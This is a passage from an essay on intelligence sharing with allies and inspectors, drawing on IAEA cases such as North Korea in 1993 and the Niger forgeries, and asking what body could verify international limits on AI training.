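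Partner governments may also be repeating each other's intelligence. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and German intelligence passed his claims to Washington. A joint German and American paper on those laboratories would have had two governments behind it, but both would have been relying on the same false claims. A joint assessment should therefore state how many separate sources it has, not just how many countries signed it.

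The Senate committee wants more of what the agencies call "intelligence diplomacy", the sharing of intelligence with a foreign government "in support of a preferred policy objective". This is useful, but it makes the ally part of the audience, whereas an ally invited to write the assessment can argue with it.

### Telling inspectors instead of the public

All these designs assume that the public should see the result. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, studies the alternative of sharing intelligence in confidence with an international organisation. A government that publishes its discovery of another country's secret nuclear site may expose its source, but if it says nothing, the work continues and other countries have no reason to act. If it tells the organisation instead, inspectors can visit the site and publish their own findings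 while the original source stays hidden.

An organisation that receives intelligence has to be able to keep it secret. For decades the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, mostly examined sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large hidden nuclear programme, and the agency began to seek intelligence from member states and to protect it better. Carnegie and Carson found that governments then shared more intelligence and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. It is hard to say how much of that fall came from better secrecy, because the agency also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s and the Cold War had just ended.

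In February 1993 the United States privately showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of two sites in North Korea that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. The photographs convinced the board, and the agency demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Inspectors can also catch mistakes by the government that informs them. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger. American agencies had held copies for months. The IAEA's staff quickly found that the documents were forged, and its director told the Security Council so on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion.

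The country under suspicion has reason to dislike the arrangement, because a government cannot easily rebut evidence it has not seen. From 2005 the IAEA received American intelligence about Iran's alleged weapons work, but it could not show Iran many of the original documents, and Iran called them fabrications. Carnegie and Carson add that countries with good intelligence gain quiet influence over an organisation that depends on their tips. Intelligence agencies can also use inspections to spy. In 1999 the press reported that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the government, which made later inspectors easier to portray as spies.

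### Who could do this for AI?

No existing body is equipped to do for AI what the IAEA does for nuclear material. An international network of government AI testers, which includes the American and British institutes, has the technical skills, but China does not belong to it and its members have no right to enter data centres. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has members from many countries, but its job is to summarise research. The IAEA knows how to protect secrets and enter sensitive buildings, but its staff's expertise and its legal powers cover nuclear material, not AI.

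The United States and China could set up a smaller body, like the joint commission created by the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American and Soviet officials used that commission to raise suspected violations privately, including the Krasnoyarsk radar. This would not require a new international organisation, but it would protect sources poorly because the accuser would have to question the accused directly.

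Inspectors could hide a visit prompted by intelligence among randomly chosen ones. Suppose the 100-megawatt agreement in the hidden-site example also let inspectors visit 20 buildings a year among all large sites with heavy power connections. If they picked 18 at random and two because of intelligence, the host could not be sure which visits intelligence had prompted. Inspectors would still need satellites or informants to find hidden sites, and a country could move its chips if it learned early which sites were on the list. Inspectors would also need a way to tell a training run from a cloud service without copying the models.

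Such a body could investigate a breach but would be of little use for establishing that a laboratory lags behind its rivals. Inspectors could establish that only by testing the laboratory's unreleased models, which no company would welcome.

For now there is no limit on AI training for inspectors to enforce. If the United States negotiates an agreement to set one, the Senate committee wants Clayton's analysts to report to the president and Congress at least 90 days before it joins. The committee asks about the other country's export controls, its dealings with China and what it might do with American technology, but not about how anyone would check that it was complying.
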